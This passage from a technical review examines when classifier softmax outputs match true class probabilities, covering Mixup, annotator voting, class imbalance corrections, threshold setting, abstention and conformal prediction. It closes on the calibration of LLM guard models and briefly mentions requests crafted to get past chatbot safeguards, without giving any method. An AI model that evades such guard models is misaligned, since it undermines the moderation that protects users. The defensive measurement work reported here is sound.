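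Chidambaram and Ge proved that for a version of Mixup that blends d + 1 examples at a time, where d is the input dimension, the average KL divergence stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of classes or how much they overlap. The proof assumes, among other things, wide gaps between groups of classes that don't overlap. Because the bound is greater than zero, the theorem doesn't show that the outputs approach p(y|x). The blended targets depend on which examples lie around an input, and they need not equal the true probabilities.

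One test with known distributions used 4,000 training points drawn from two equally common classes. Each point consisted of 300 numbers, which were standard normal in one class and had a mean of 0.25, 0.05 or 0.01 in the other. The table shows the cross-entropy on 1,000 test points, with the calibration error in brackets. The Bayes error and the lowest possible cross-entropy follow from the distributions.

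| Mean of second class | Bayes error | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Ordinary training and temperature scaling | Mixup with pairs | Mixup with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.04 | 0.26 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.12) | 0.27 (0.20) |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.61 | 3.73 (0.40) | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.68 (0.05) |
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.69 | 4.30 (0.47) | 0.82 (0.19) | 0.74 (0.10) |

Ordinary training seems to get much worse as the overlap grows, while Mixup gets only slightly worse. But the cross-entropies reported for temperature scaling, 3.73 and 4.30, can't be the best that the method can do. With two classes, a very high temperature makes every output 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. A search for the best temperature should therefore never end with a cross-entropy far above 0.69, so this one probably stopped long before it reached the optimum.

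Always answering 0.5 would also do better than both versions of Mixup at a mean of 0.01, and better than the version with pairs at 0.05. Mixup usefully prevented extreme outputs, but the networks learned almost nothing about which points were more likely to belong to which class. When the classes were well separated, Mixup increased the calibration error.

Chidambaram and Ge also created overlap in image collections. They paired each class with another and gave a share of the training images the label of the partner class. With 0, 25 and 50 percent of the images mislabelled, the cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 was 2.01, 3.21 and 5.95 with temperature scaling and 0.82, 1.31 and 1.77 with Mixup. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.69, 1.68 and 4.18 with temperature scaling and 0.34, 0.85 and 1.50 with Mixup. Three of the temperature-scaling values exceed 2.30, the cross-entropy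 of equal outputs for all ten classes, so the search for the temperature probably missed the best value here as well.

On SVHN, ordinary training made fewer errors than Mixup but had a much higher cross-entropy, so the high cross-entropy came from extreme outputs rather than poor accuracy. Mixup's outputs were also far from the true probabilities. With half the labels switched, a network that gave 0.5 to each of the two possible classes for every image would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, well below Mixup's 1.77.

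### Two opposite patterns of error

Pan and colleagues found large errors where one class dominates, whereas Chidambaram and Ge found them where classes overlap. The findings are compatible because the networks in the two studies fail in different ways.

Suppose a network has memorised its labels and gives each new input the label of a nearby training example, as an output of 0 or 1. That label is class 1 with probability p. The absolute error is then 1 − p with probability p, and p with probability 1 − p, so it averages

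2p(1 − p) = (1 − s²)/2,

where s is the inter-class sparsity. The error is 0.5 where the classes are equally likely and zero where one is certain. This is the reverse of the pattern for constant outputs of 0.5. In the setting of Pan and colleagues with unequal spreads, the memorising network would have an average error of 0.04 at −7, where class 1 is almost certain, and 0.49 at −10, in the overlap, compared with 0.48 and 0.06 for constant outputs of 0.5.

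The number of input features helps determine which pattern appears. Pan and colleagues used 10,000 examples with a single input feature, so examples with different labels lie very close together in the overlap. A network of moderate size can't fit each label there and has to average them, which is what a good estimate requires. Its large errors are more likely to occur where there are few examples. With 300 input features, every example is isolated, and a large network can fit each label separately.

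The measured error also depends on which inputs it is averaged over. Pan and colleagues averaged over evenly spaced inputs, while Chidambaram and Ge averaged over new data from the same source as the training data. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, much of the data lies where the classes overlap, so errors there have a large effect on the average.

For a real classifier, comparing the cross-entropy on training data and new data can suggest which outputs are least reliable. If it is close to zero on the training data and much higher on new data, the network has probably memorised labels, and its outputs are likely to be least reliable for ambiguous inputs. If the two losses are similar, the outputs are more likely to be inaccurate for rare inputs.

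### What a majority vote does to the probabilities

Many datasets store one label per item that summarises the answers of several people. Suppose 70 percent of radiologists would call a certain kind of scan suspicious, and three of them, chosen independently, vote on each scan. The majority says "suspicious" with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

A network trained on the majority labels minimizes cross-entropy by outputting 0.784. This is the correct p(y|x) for the majority's verdict, but too high as the probability that one radiologist would be suspicious. More training data doesn't help, because it brings the output closer to 0.784. A reliability diagram doesn't reveal the difference if the test labels are also majority votes.

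Curation has a similar effect. Suppose the makers of a dataset keep only the scans on which all three radiologists agree. All three say "suspicious" with probability 0.343 and "not suspicious" with probability 0.027, so the share of the remaining scans labelled "suspicious" is 0.343/0.370, or 0.927.

| Share of individuals choosing class 1 | Majority of three | Majority of nine | Unanimous cases only (three people) | Cases kept if unanimous |
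|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 28% |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.901 | 0.927 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 73% |

Taking a majority vote among annotators, or keeping only the cases where they all agree, shrinks small probabilities by the largest factor. If one radiologist in 20 would call a scan suspicious, a majority of three would do so for about 1 in 138 such scans. If only the scans on which all three agree are kept, about 1 in 6,900 of those is labeled suspicious. For a small probability p, the majority label has a probability of roughly 3p², so a minority opinion that a doctor might want to hear about almost disappears from the labels.

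Majority voting also makes the label probabilities harder to estimate, because it squares small probabilities and so halves the exponent α in the small value bound. With d = 4, β = 2 and α = 1 for individual answers, improving the guarantee tenfold takes 100 times as much data when the labels are individual answers and about 215 times as much when they are majority votes.

Removing disputed cases also changes the input density. In the table, the rule keeps 73 percent of the cases where nine in ten annotators would choose the same label, but only 25 percent of those where annotators are evenly split. The network is therefore trained on fewer of the inputs for which intermediate outputs would be correct. This may be part of why the classes in curated datasets look well separated.

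Whether voting makes the labels better or worse depends on what the output should predict. Suppose every scan has a definite answer that a careful reader could see. If three radiologists each independently get it right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, so voting removes some mistakes. If only a biopsy could settle the answer, the probability of cancer need not be either 0.7 or 0.784. And if the output should show how far experts disagree, voting discards the disagreement the network should learn, as in Kohli's experiment.

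Knowing how the labels were made sometimes makes it possible to undo the effect. When three people label each example independently and only unanimous cases are kept, the log-odds are multiplied by exactly 3. Dividing a two-class network's logits by a temperature of 3 then recovers the probability that one person chooses each class, provided the network has learned the probabilities for the kept cases correctly. No single temperature works for majority labels from three people, because the vote multiplies the log-odds by about 1.5 when the probability is near 0.5 and by almost 2 when it is very small. If p is the probability that one person chooses a class, the majority chooses it with probability 3p² − 2p³, and setting this equal to the network's output and solving for p gives the individual probability.

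Both corrections assume that three annotators labeled every case and that they answered independently. But annotators may confer or see a colleague's answer first. A safer method is to collect single, unfiltered labels for a new sample of cases and recalibrate the outputs against those labels. The sample has to include the kinds of cases that curation removed, because the network had few or no examples of them to learn from.

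## When class priors matter: rare classes and changed base rates

Curating a dataset often changes how common each class is. A hospital might train a classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, then use it where one patient in a hundred is ill. For almost every input, the true probability of illness then differs from what it was in the training data. Pan and colleagues found that the prior had little effect on the error, but they used the same priors in training and testing, and always had plenty of examples of both classes.

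### The prior as an added constant

With two Gaussian classes, the prior only added a constant to the log-odds. The same holds for any number of classes and any distribution of inputs. By Bayes' rule, a network gives the true probabilities if its logit for class k is log f(x|y=k) + log πₖ, where πₖ is the class's prior. The network can represent log πₖ with a bias, a constant added to the logit.

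These output biases are easy to learn. At the minimum of the training cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to each bias is zero, so a class's average output over the training cases equals its share of the labels. Even a small sample gives a usable estimate of that share. With 1,000 cases of a class among 10,000, the log-odds of the prior are typically off by 0.03. With only ten cases, they are off by about 0.3, so the odds are off by roughly a third.

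### Classes with few examples

At a prior of 0.1 percent, 10,000 samples contain about ten examples of the rare class. Ten examples are far too few for the network to learn both how common the class is and what its inputs look like.

Suppose a symptom occurs in 20 percent of people with a rare disease. The observed share with the symptom would typically be off by 1.3 percentage points among 1,000 ill people and by 13 among ten. If the disease has a prior of 0.1 percent, collecting 1,000 ill people would take a million samples.

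In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) measured this instability in simulations with 8 or 16 input variables. When 20 percent of cases had the event, logistic regression and three more flexible methods were well calibrated. At 2 percent, their outputs were about right on average over 2,000 simulated datasets, but the calibration curves varied widely from one dataset to the next. A hospital that trains a model on its only dataset could therefore still get poorly calibrated probabilities.

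Image collections show a similar problem, though researchers usually report accuracy rather than probabilities. In one version of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the most common class has 500 training images and the rarest has five. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports accuracies of 62.4 percent for the frequent classes and 26.1 percent for the rare ones, even after a correction for the priors. The rare classes are rare only because researchers removed images from them, so the gap is probably due to the missing examples.

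### What resampling does to the outputs

Many practitioners balance the classes before training. Undersampling discards cases of the common class, and oversampling repeats cases of the rare one. SMOTE, a variant of oversampling, creates artificial cases between existing rare ones. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged but multiplies the loss on each case by a number that is larger for rare classes.

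All of these replace the real prior with an artificial one. For two classes, balancing changes the log-odds of the prior from log[π/(1 − π)] to 0, so if a network learns the balanced data perfectly, its output log-odds are wrong by that constant for every input. The calibration intercept measures such errors. It is the number we must add to the output log-odds to make the outputs right on average, so after balancing it should be close to log[π/(1 − π)].

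van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found almost exactly this for logistic regression. With events in 1, 10 and 30 percent of cases, the constants are −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85. The median intercepts after balancing were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. Without balancing, they stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with several kinds of model. The table lists some of its intercepts next to the constant. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

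| Prediction and model | Share with the label | Constant | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Surviving sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 |
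| Low blood sugar next week, gradient boosting | 9.6% | −2.24 | −0.12 | −1.02 | −1.00 |

Undersampling raised the neural network's Brier score from 0.098 to 0.183 but lowered its AUC only from 0.83 to 0.82. In the sepsis data, the label is survival, the common outcome, so balancing the classes made the outputs too low instead of too high.

The last row doesn't fit, probably because the label was more common in the test data than the stated 9.6 percent. If that figure were right, always answering 0.096 would give a Brier score of 0.087, but the model trained without resampling scored 0.138. A share of 27 percent in both the training and test data would produce an intercept of about −1.0.

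Oversampling had much less effect on the model for death within 48 hours, likely because a flexible model can fit a training case exactly whether it appears once or twenty times. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) make this point about reweighting, which changes little once a network fits every label. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, a random forest also stayed well calibrated after oversampling when 20 percent of cases had the event.

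Adding a constant to the log-odds after resampling corrects the intercept but not the calibration slope, the factor by which the log-odds should be multiplied. A slope below 1 means the predictions are over-confident. The neural network for diabetes had a slope of 0.62 with SMOTE and 0.91 without resampling.

Balancing rarely helps enough to justify the recalibration it requires. People often use it because a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 almost never predicts a rare class, but lowering the threshold to the class's prior has the same effect. An output equal to the prior without balancing corresponds to an output of 0.5 with it. In data on ovarian tumours, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that logistic regression recognised about 30 percent of malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing and lowering the threshold each raised this to between 69 and 75 percent. In simulations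 by Carriero and colleagues with 2 percent events, balancing did improve how random forests and support vector machines ranked patients. In such cases it may be worth balancing and then recalibrating.

### Does training on imbalanced data understate rare classes?

*Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (Wallace and Dahabreh, 2012) reported that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate probabilities for the minority class. The near-zero intercepts for logistic regression trained without balancing the classes show no such bias.

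The disagreement is partly about how to measure the error. In a 2014 follow-up paper, Wallace and Dahabreh computed the Brier score separately for minority cases and concluded that undersampling improved the estimates. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues object that a lower score on minority cases means only that the model's outputs for those cases are closer to 1.

The example of 1,000 patients with two tests illustrates the objection. The true probabilities average only 0.62 over the 100 ill patients, and their Brier score on those patients is 0.24. A classifier that learned perfectly from balanced data would give every patient a higher probability of illness, lowering the score on the ill patients to 0.07. But the score over all 1,000 patients would rise from 0.038 to 0.075, as high as for the classifier that was not given the results of test B.

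### Correcting for a new base rate

If we know the priors in training and in use, we can correct the outputs without retraining. The correction assumes that f(x|y) is the same in both places. We divide each output by the class's training prior, multiply it by the new prior, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

corrected q(y=k|x) = (πₖ new / πₖ training) q(y=k|x) / Σⱼ (πⱼ new / πⱼ training) q(y=j|x).

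With two classes, correcting for a changed base rate multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Suppose a network learned from data in which half of the patients were ill, and a clinic uses it on patients of whom 1 percent are ill. An output of 0.9 for illness corresponds to odds of 9. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99 and the corrected probability is 1/12, or about 0.083.

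Counting people gives the same answer. An output of 0.9 at equal priors means that the input is nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy, as it would be if it occurred in 9 percent of ill people and 1 percent of healthy people. In a population of 10,000 with 100 ill people, 9 ill and 99 healthy people would then have that input. The probability that a person with that input is ill is therefore 9/108, or about 0.083.

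| Output when trained at 50 percent | Corrected for 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 0.95 | 0.161 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.910 |

The correction can also enlarge small errors. If an over-confident network outputs 0.99 where 0.95 would be right, the difference of 0.04 becomes 0.34 after the correction. The outputs therefore need to be calibrated at the training prior first. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested such a correction on simulated data and on records from a large stroke trial. It reports very poor calibration for uncorrected models trained on balanced data, and generally better results with the correction.

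### Estimating the new prior from unlabelled data

Often nobody knows the new prior. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from new inputs without labels:

1. Start with the training prior as the guess.
2. Correct the output for every new case, using the current guess as the new prior.
3. Average the corrected outputs for each class. These averages are the next guess.
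4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

The method relies on the fact that p(y|x), averaged over all inputs, equals p(y), so the third step returns the correct prior unchanged. This is an example of the EM algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some data are missing. Each round never lowers the probability of the new inputs under the model.

A classifier that uses only test A, trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, outputs 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. In a group where 10 percent are ill, 26 percent test positive, so the average output is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.356. Repeatedly correcting the outputs with the latest average as the base rate, then averaging again, gives 0.269, 0.217 and 0.185, and the averages continue down to 0.10.

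An older method uses the classifier's decisions instead of its outputs. The test is positive for 80 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. Let π be the share of patients who are ill. Since 26 percent of all patients test positive, 0.26 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), which gives π = 0.10 directly. The two methods agree here because the classifier has only two outputs. With more detailed outputs, the older method discards information.

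Saerens and colleagues compared both on ringnorm, the artificial benchmark with 20 inputs and unequal variances. They trained small softmax networks on 500 cases of each class and applied them to test sets with different class priors.

| True prior | EM estimate | Estimate from decisions | Accuracy before correction | After EM correction | With the true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
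| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The estimated priors lean towards the training prior of 50 percent. This barely affects accuracy but matters more for the probabilities. Using a prior of 14.7 percent instead of 10 percent raises the odds by 55 percent in every case, which turns a true probability of 0.30 into 0.40. For a class with a true prior of 1 percent, overestimating the prior by a few percentage points would make the odds several times too high. Saerens and colleagues did not test priors below 10 percent.

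For ringnorm, where the true probabilities are known, the average absolute error of the network's outputs before correction was about 0.11 with 1,000 training cases and 0.20 with 100. The estimate of a true prior of 20 percent only worsened from about 22 to 24 percent, because errors on single cases partly cancel in the average.

### When the inputs within a class also change

The assumption that f(x|y) is unchanged is plausible if the new data contain the same kinds of ill and healthy people and only the ratio of ill to healthy differs. It often fails when the mix of people within a class changes. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and estimating their new proportions from unlabelled data.

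Suppose the illness is milder at a new clinic, so that test A is positive for only 50 percent of ill patients instead of 80 percent. If 10 percent of patients are ill, 23 percent of all patients test positive. The procedure assumes the test's old positive rates, so it estimates a prior of 5 percent. It then gives a patient who tests positive a 0.17 probability of being ill, when the correct value is 0.22. With the true prior of 10 percent, it would give 0.31, which is a larger error.

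In this example, we can't tell from the unlabelled data whether the assumption holds, because the old rates are consistent with any share of positive tests between 20 and 80 percent. If only 15 percent tested positive, no prior would fit, and we would know that the assumption had failed. More detailed outputs allow a stricter check. If f(x|y) hasn't changed, the new outputs should look like a mixture of the outputs for ill and healthy cases in held-out data from the original source. A poor fit for every possible mixture shows that f(x|y) has changed, but a good fit doesn't prove that it has stayed the same.

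Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether the prior has changed, but it assumes that f(x|y) has not. In the clinic with milder illness, where that assumption fails, the test could show a highly significant change in the prior and the resulting correction could still be wrong.

Some labelled cases from the new clinic allow a better check. If only the prior has changed, the outputs for confirmed ill patients should have the same distribution as for ill patients from the original source, and the same should hold for healthy patients. If the classifier was previously calibrated, its outputs should also be off by the same amount in log-odds at every output level. An error that varies with the output or between groups of patients suggests that something else has changed.

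A base rate can also change because the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose age determines the risk of a disease, and a clinic with older patients has a base rate of 20 percent instead of 10. If a 70-year-old's risk is 0.20, it is the same at either base rate, so the original output is right and the correction would wrongly raise it to 0.36. Whether to apply the correction therefore depends on why the base rate differs.

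### Logit adjustment

Researchers working on image collections with many rare classes often want every class to count equally. Menon and colleagues subtract the logarithm of each class's training prior from its logit and choose the class with the highest result. This is the correction formula with equal new priors, which cancel because they add the same constant to every logit. Menon and colleagues note that the idea is much older than their paper.

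They measured the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class is 100 times as common as the rarest, the adjustment lowered this error from 27.2 to 22.6 percent. Multiplying the logarithm by the best-performing constant lowered it further, to 19.1 percent. If the outputs had equalled p(y|x), a multiplier of 1 would have been best, so the further gain suggests that they did not.

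Menon and colleagues also make the adjustment during training, by adding the logarithm of each class's prior to its logit inside the loss. The network's logits then no longer have to include the prior, and their softmax estimates the probabilities that would hold if all classes were equally common. To get p(y|x), a user has to add the logarithm of the real prior back to each logit before taking the softmax. With two classes, an output of 0.9 for a class with a 1 percent prior again becomes 0.083.

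Menon and colleagues warn that correcting for class imbalance twice is a mistake. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rare classes from 26.1 to 31.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on the frequent classes from 62.4 to 48.7 percent and overall accuracy from 47.2 to 45.0 percent.

The prior that a network has learned may also differ from the class shares, for example because of other changes to its training. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore uses the network's average output for each class as the prior instead. This improved the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on two large image collections. However, no choice of constant can make up for having too few examples of a class. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes the same f(x|y) in training and testing, and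 that a handful of images may represent a rare class too poorly for this to hold.

### Priors compared with density and sparsity

The prior matters less than density or the shape of the log-odds when every class has many examples and the base rates stay the same, as in the one-dimensional study by Pan and colleagues. Their experiment doesn't establish the ranking for rare classes, where density and the prior are hard to separate. In a region that belongs almost entirely to one class, the input density is nearly πₖ f(x|y=k), the class's prior times its own density. Lowering that prior from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the region about a hundred times less dense, so a researcher could mistake an error caused by the prior for one caused by low density. Where the rare class overlaps with a common one, the density can be high even though the training data contain almost no examples of the rare class there.

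The ranking is also untested for photographs with unequal priors, where even 1,000 examples of a class may be too few because each input has thousands of numbers. It also doesn't apply when the base rate changes after training. A drop from 50 to 1 percent lowers the correct log-odds by 4.60 at every input, including in the densest parts of the data, and an uncorrected model doesn't account for this shift.

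## Using the outputs in decisions where errors do harm

The harm from a wrong probability depends on the decision based on it. The severity of the possible mistakes determines the threshold for acting, and the outputs need to be most accurate near that threshold.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to order a follow-up test. Let M be the cost of missing an ill patient and A the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient whose probability of illness is p, ordering the test has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and not ordering it has an expected cost of pM. Ordering the test is cheaper when

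p > A / (A + M).

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, and 0.01 if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

With those costs, suppose a patient's true probability is 0.03 and the output is 0.001. The absolute error is only 0.029, but the output is below the threshold, so the doctor doesn't order the test. The expected cost of that decision is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, compared with 0.97 for ordering the test. A second patient has a true probability of 0.30 and an output of 0.60. This error is about ten times larger but does no harm, because both numbers are above the threshold and the doctor would order the test either way.

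In general, an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold t increases the expected harm by (A + M) × |p − t|, which is 100 × 0.02 = 2.00 for the first patient. An error that leaves the estimate on the correct side adds no expected harm.

The average calibration error can be close to zero even when a model makes such errors. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 patients are like the first one and the outputs for all the others are exactly right. The expected calibration error is then at most 0.02 × 0.029, or about 0.0006, where 0 is perfect. But about 30 of those 1,000 patients are ill, and the doctor misses all of them. When the decision threshold is close to 0 or 1, the accuracy of outputs near the threshold can matter more than average calibration.

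Someone who doesn't trust the outputs as probabilities can instead choose the cut-off whose errors do the least total harm on labelled cases. This requires only that the outputs rank patients correctly. If the outputs are all too low, the best cut-off might be 0.0005 instead of 0.01. But the cut-off has to be found again whenever the base rates or the harm done by each kind of error change, and it can't help a patient whom the classifier ranks below people with a much lower risk.

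### Leaving uncertain cases to someone else

A third option is to abstain and pass the case to a person or a slower system. Suppose a specialist's review costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer. With the costs above, review has the lowest expected cost when both 99p and 1 − p exceed 0.5, which means p is between about 0.005 and 0.5.

Many systems use a simpler rule and accept a prediction if the largest softmax output is above a cut-off. The share of cases they accept is the coverage. This works fairly well on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared five scores for deciding which predictions of one ResNet-18 to accept. Scores based on confidence did at least as well as those based on an image's distance from the training classes. A combination of three signals was worse in that it could not be used to certify an error rate below 5 percent with 250 labelled images for setting the cut-off.

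Certifying with 95 percent confidence that a classifier's error rate is below 5 percent takes 59 accepted cases, even if the classifier makes no errors, and certifying that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299.

*ShiftGuard* used only images of the kind the network was trained on, so its result doesn't extend to low-density regions, where confidence can be high and wrong. For example, in the setting of Pan and colleagues with unequal spreads, the output for class 1 at −12 is near 1, but the true probability is 0.001. A rule that accepts every output above 0.9 would accept this one. The patient with an output of 0.001 would also go unreviewed, because that output is below 0.005. Catching such cases requires a separate signal, such as proximity or disagreement within an ensemble.

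Some networks are designed to output an uncertainty estimate along with the class probabilities. Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed (2026) point out in *MedFormer-UR* that softmax outputs express a relative preference between classes, not the amount of evidence behind it. Their network estimates a non-negative amount of evidence for each class in each part of a medical image. It adds 1 to each amount, then divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the same sum. With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 98 for each, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is about 0.01.

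Sibhai and colleagues report calibration errors 18 to 35 percent lower across mammograms, ultrasound, MRI and tissue slides. Lower calibration error doesn't establish that the evidence is small where training examples are few. A trained network outputs the evidence, and that network may extrapolate as badly as any other.

### Sorting reports of faulty medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) trained a small network to sort 266,170 of these reports into four outcomes from their text. They removed sentences that gave away the outcome. The outcomes were 185,477 malfunctions, 44,995 injuries, 33,897 serious injuries and 1,801 deaths.

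The network has a fifth output, r, for abstaining. The loss is −log(kq + r), where q is the output for the true class and k sets the reward for a correct prediction relative to abstaining. The network accepts a report when its largest class output exceeds r.

At a target coverage of 90 percent, accuracy on the accepted reports was 97.23 percent, compared with 94.68 percent for an ordinary network that classified every report. On the test set of about 53,000 reports, this reduces errors from roughly 2,830 to 1,330 but leaves about 5,300 reports for a person to read.

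Butt and colleagues' method seems to respond to class overlap, which is aleatoric uncertainty, although they describe it as a way to handle epistemic uncertainty. In their formulas, the best value of r at an input depends only on k and the true class probabilities. With two classes and k = 1.5, for example, r should be 0.3 where the more likely class has a probability of 0.9, and 0.9 where it has a probability of 0.7, however many training examples there are. In their illustration with two input features, the rejected points lie mostly along the boundaries between classes.

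The class outputs also stop being estimates of p(y|x). In the first of those two cases, the best output for the more likely class is 0.7, although its true probability is 0.9. Butt and colleagues prove that the class outputs equal the true probabilities only when k is larger than the number of classes, in which case the network never abstains.

Their synthetic data on soldering defects show how class overlap limits the benefit of abstaining. Abstaining on less than 10 percent of cases raised accuracy from 95.10 to 98.17 percent, cutting the error rate by 63 percent. When the classes overlapped more, accuracy rose only from 87.59 to 89.94 percent, cutting the error rate by 19 percent. Errors then occur over a wide range of ambiguous inputs, so a tenth of the cases can't include most of them. Passing ambiguous cases to a person helps only if the person has information that the network lacks.

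The accuracy on device reports should be read with some caution because the researchers used keywords to separate serious injuries from others, and because near-identical reports of the same event may appear in both the training and test data. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how often the network makes the most harmful errors. Deaths make up 0.7 percent of the reports, so a network that misclassified every death could still be more than 99 percent accurate.

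### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single class or a probability. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, written with several European measurement institutes, describe the most common version:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the softmax output for the true class.
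3. Choose the acceptable share of misses, α, and sort the scores. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.
4. For a new input, include every class whose score is at or below the limit.

With 999 cases and an α of 0.1, the limit is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the set contains every class with an output of at least 0.10. For the camera frame with outputs of 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07, the set is "no creature" and "person".

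The true class of a new case then falls in the set with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is between 0.900 and 0.901 here. This holds for any classifier, even an untrained one, though the sets would then be very large. It requires only that the new case and the labelled cases be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the base rate or a new kind of input violates this condition.

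Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80 percent of inputs are easy and their prediction sets contain the true class 95 percent of the time, the sets for the other 20 percent can be right only 70 percent of the time and average coverage will still be 90 percent. For a disease that affects 1 percent of patients, answering "healthy" for everybody is right 99 percent of the time but misses every ill patient. Setting a separate threshold for each class prevents this, but guaranteeing 99 percent coverage among ill patients requires at least 99 labelled ill patients. Even then, the guarantee doesn't give p(y|x) for any class in the set.

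The size of a prediction set could warn users about difficult inputs, because the set can grow. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, found that set size often fails to do this when the scores come from softmax outputs alone. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-100 gave a top output of 1.0 for an easy image and 0.998 for a hard one, even though it ranked the hard image's true class 27th.

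The logits separated the two images much better. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is the negative of the free energy. This logarithm was 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one. Adding 10 to every logit raises the logarithm by 10 but leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, so the logarithm contains information that is lost in the softmax outputs. The method multiplies each score by a factor that grows with the logarithm, which makes sets larger when the logits are low.

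The table gives the average number of classes per prediction set, at 90 percent coverage, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on familiar images and on photographs of scenes that belong to none of its 100 classes. APS adds classes from the highest output down until the sum of their outputs is high enough. RAPS and SAPS also penalise large sets.

| Score | Familiar, softmax only | Unfamiliar, softmax only | Familiar, with energy | Unfamiliar, with energy |
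|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| SAPS | 2.87 | 3.78 | 2.87 | 5.55 |

With softmax alone, RAPS sets grew by less than one class on images the network could not possibly classify correctly. APS sets roughly doubled, so the failure is partly due to RAPS's penalty on long sets. Even with the energy factor, RAPS and SAPS sets contained fewer than six classes, which a user could easily mistake for a sensible shortlist.

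Akhavan Attar and colleagues also argue that the energy measures how common an input is. But their proof is about a density that they define from the logits. Cross-entropy doesn't force that density to match f(x), because adding the same number to all the logits at an input doesn't change the loss. Users therefore have to test each network to see whether its energy is high for rare inputs.

### Screening what language models read and write

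Companies that run chatbots often use a guard model, a second language model that classifies users' requests and the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes the usual mechanism. The guard computes logits for "safe" and "unsafe", a softmax converts these to probabilities, and the system blocks the text if the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold that the operator can set. The threshold has its intended meaning only if the softmax output is close to the true probability.

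In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on public test sets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 percent for requests and 11.4 percent for answers. In several guards, most outputs had confidence above 90 percent. On requests designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard classified well, but its calibration error was 34.9 percent. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 92.8 percent.

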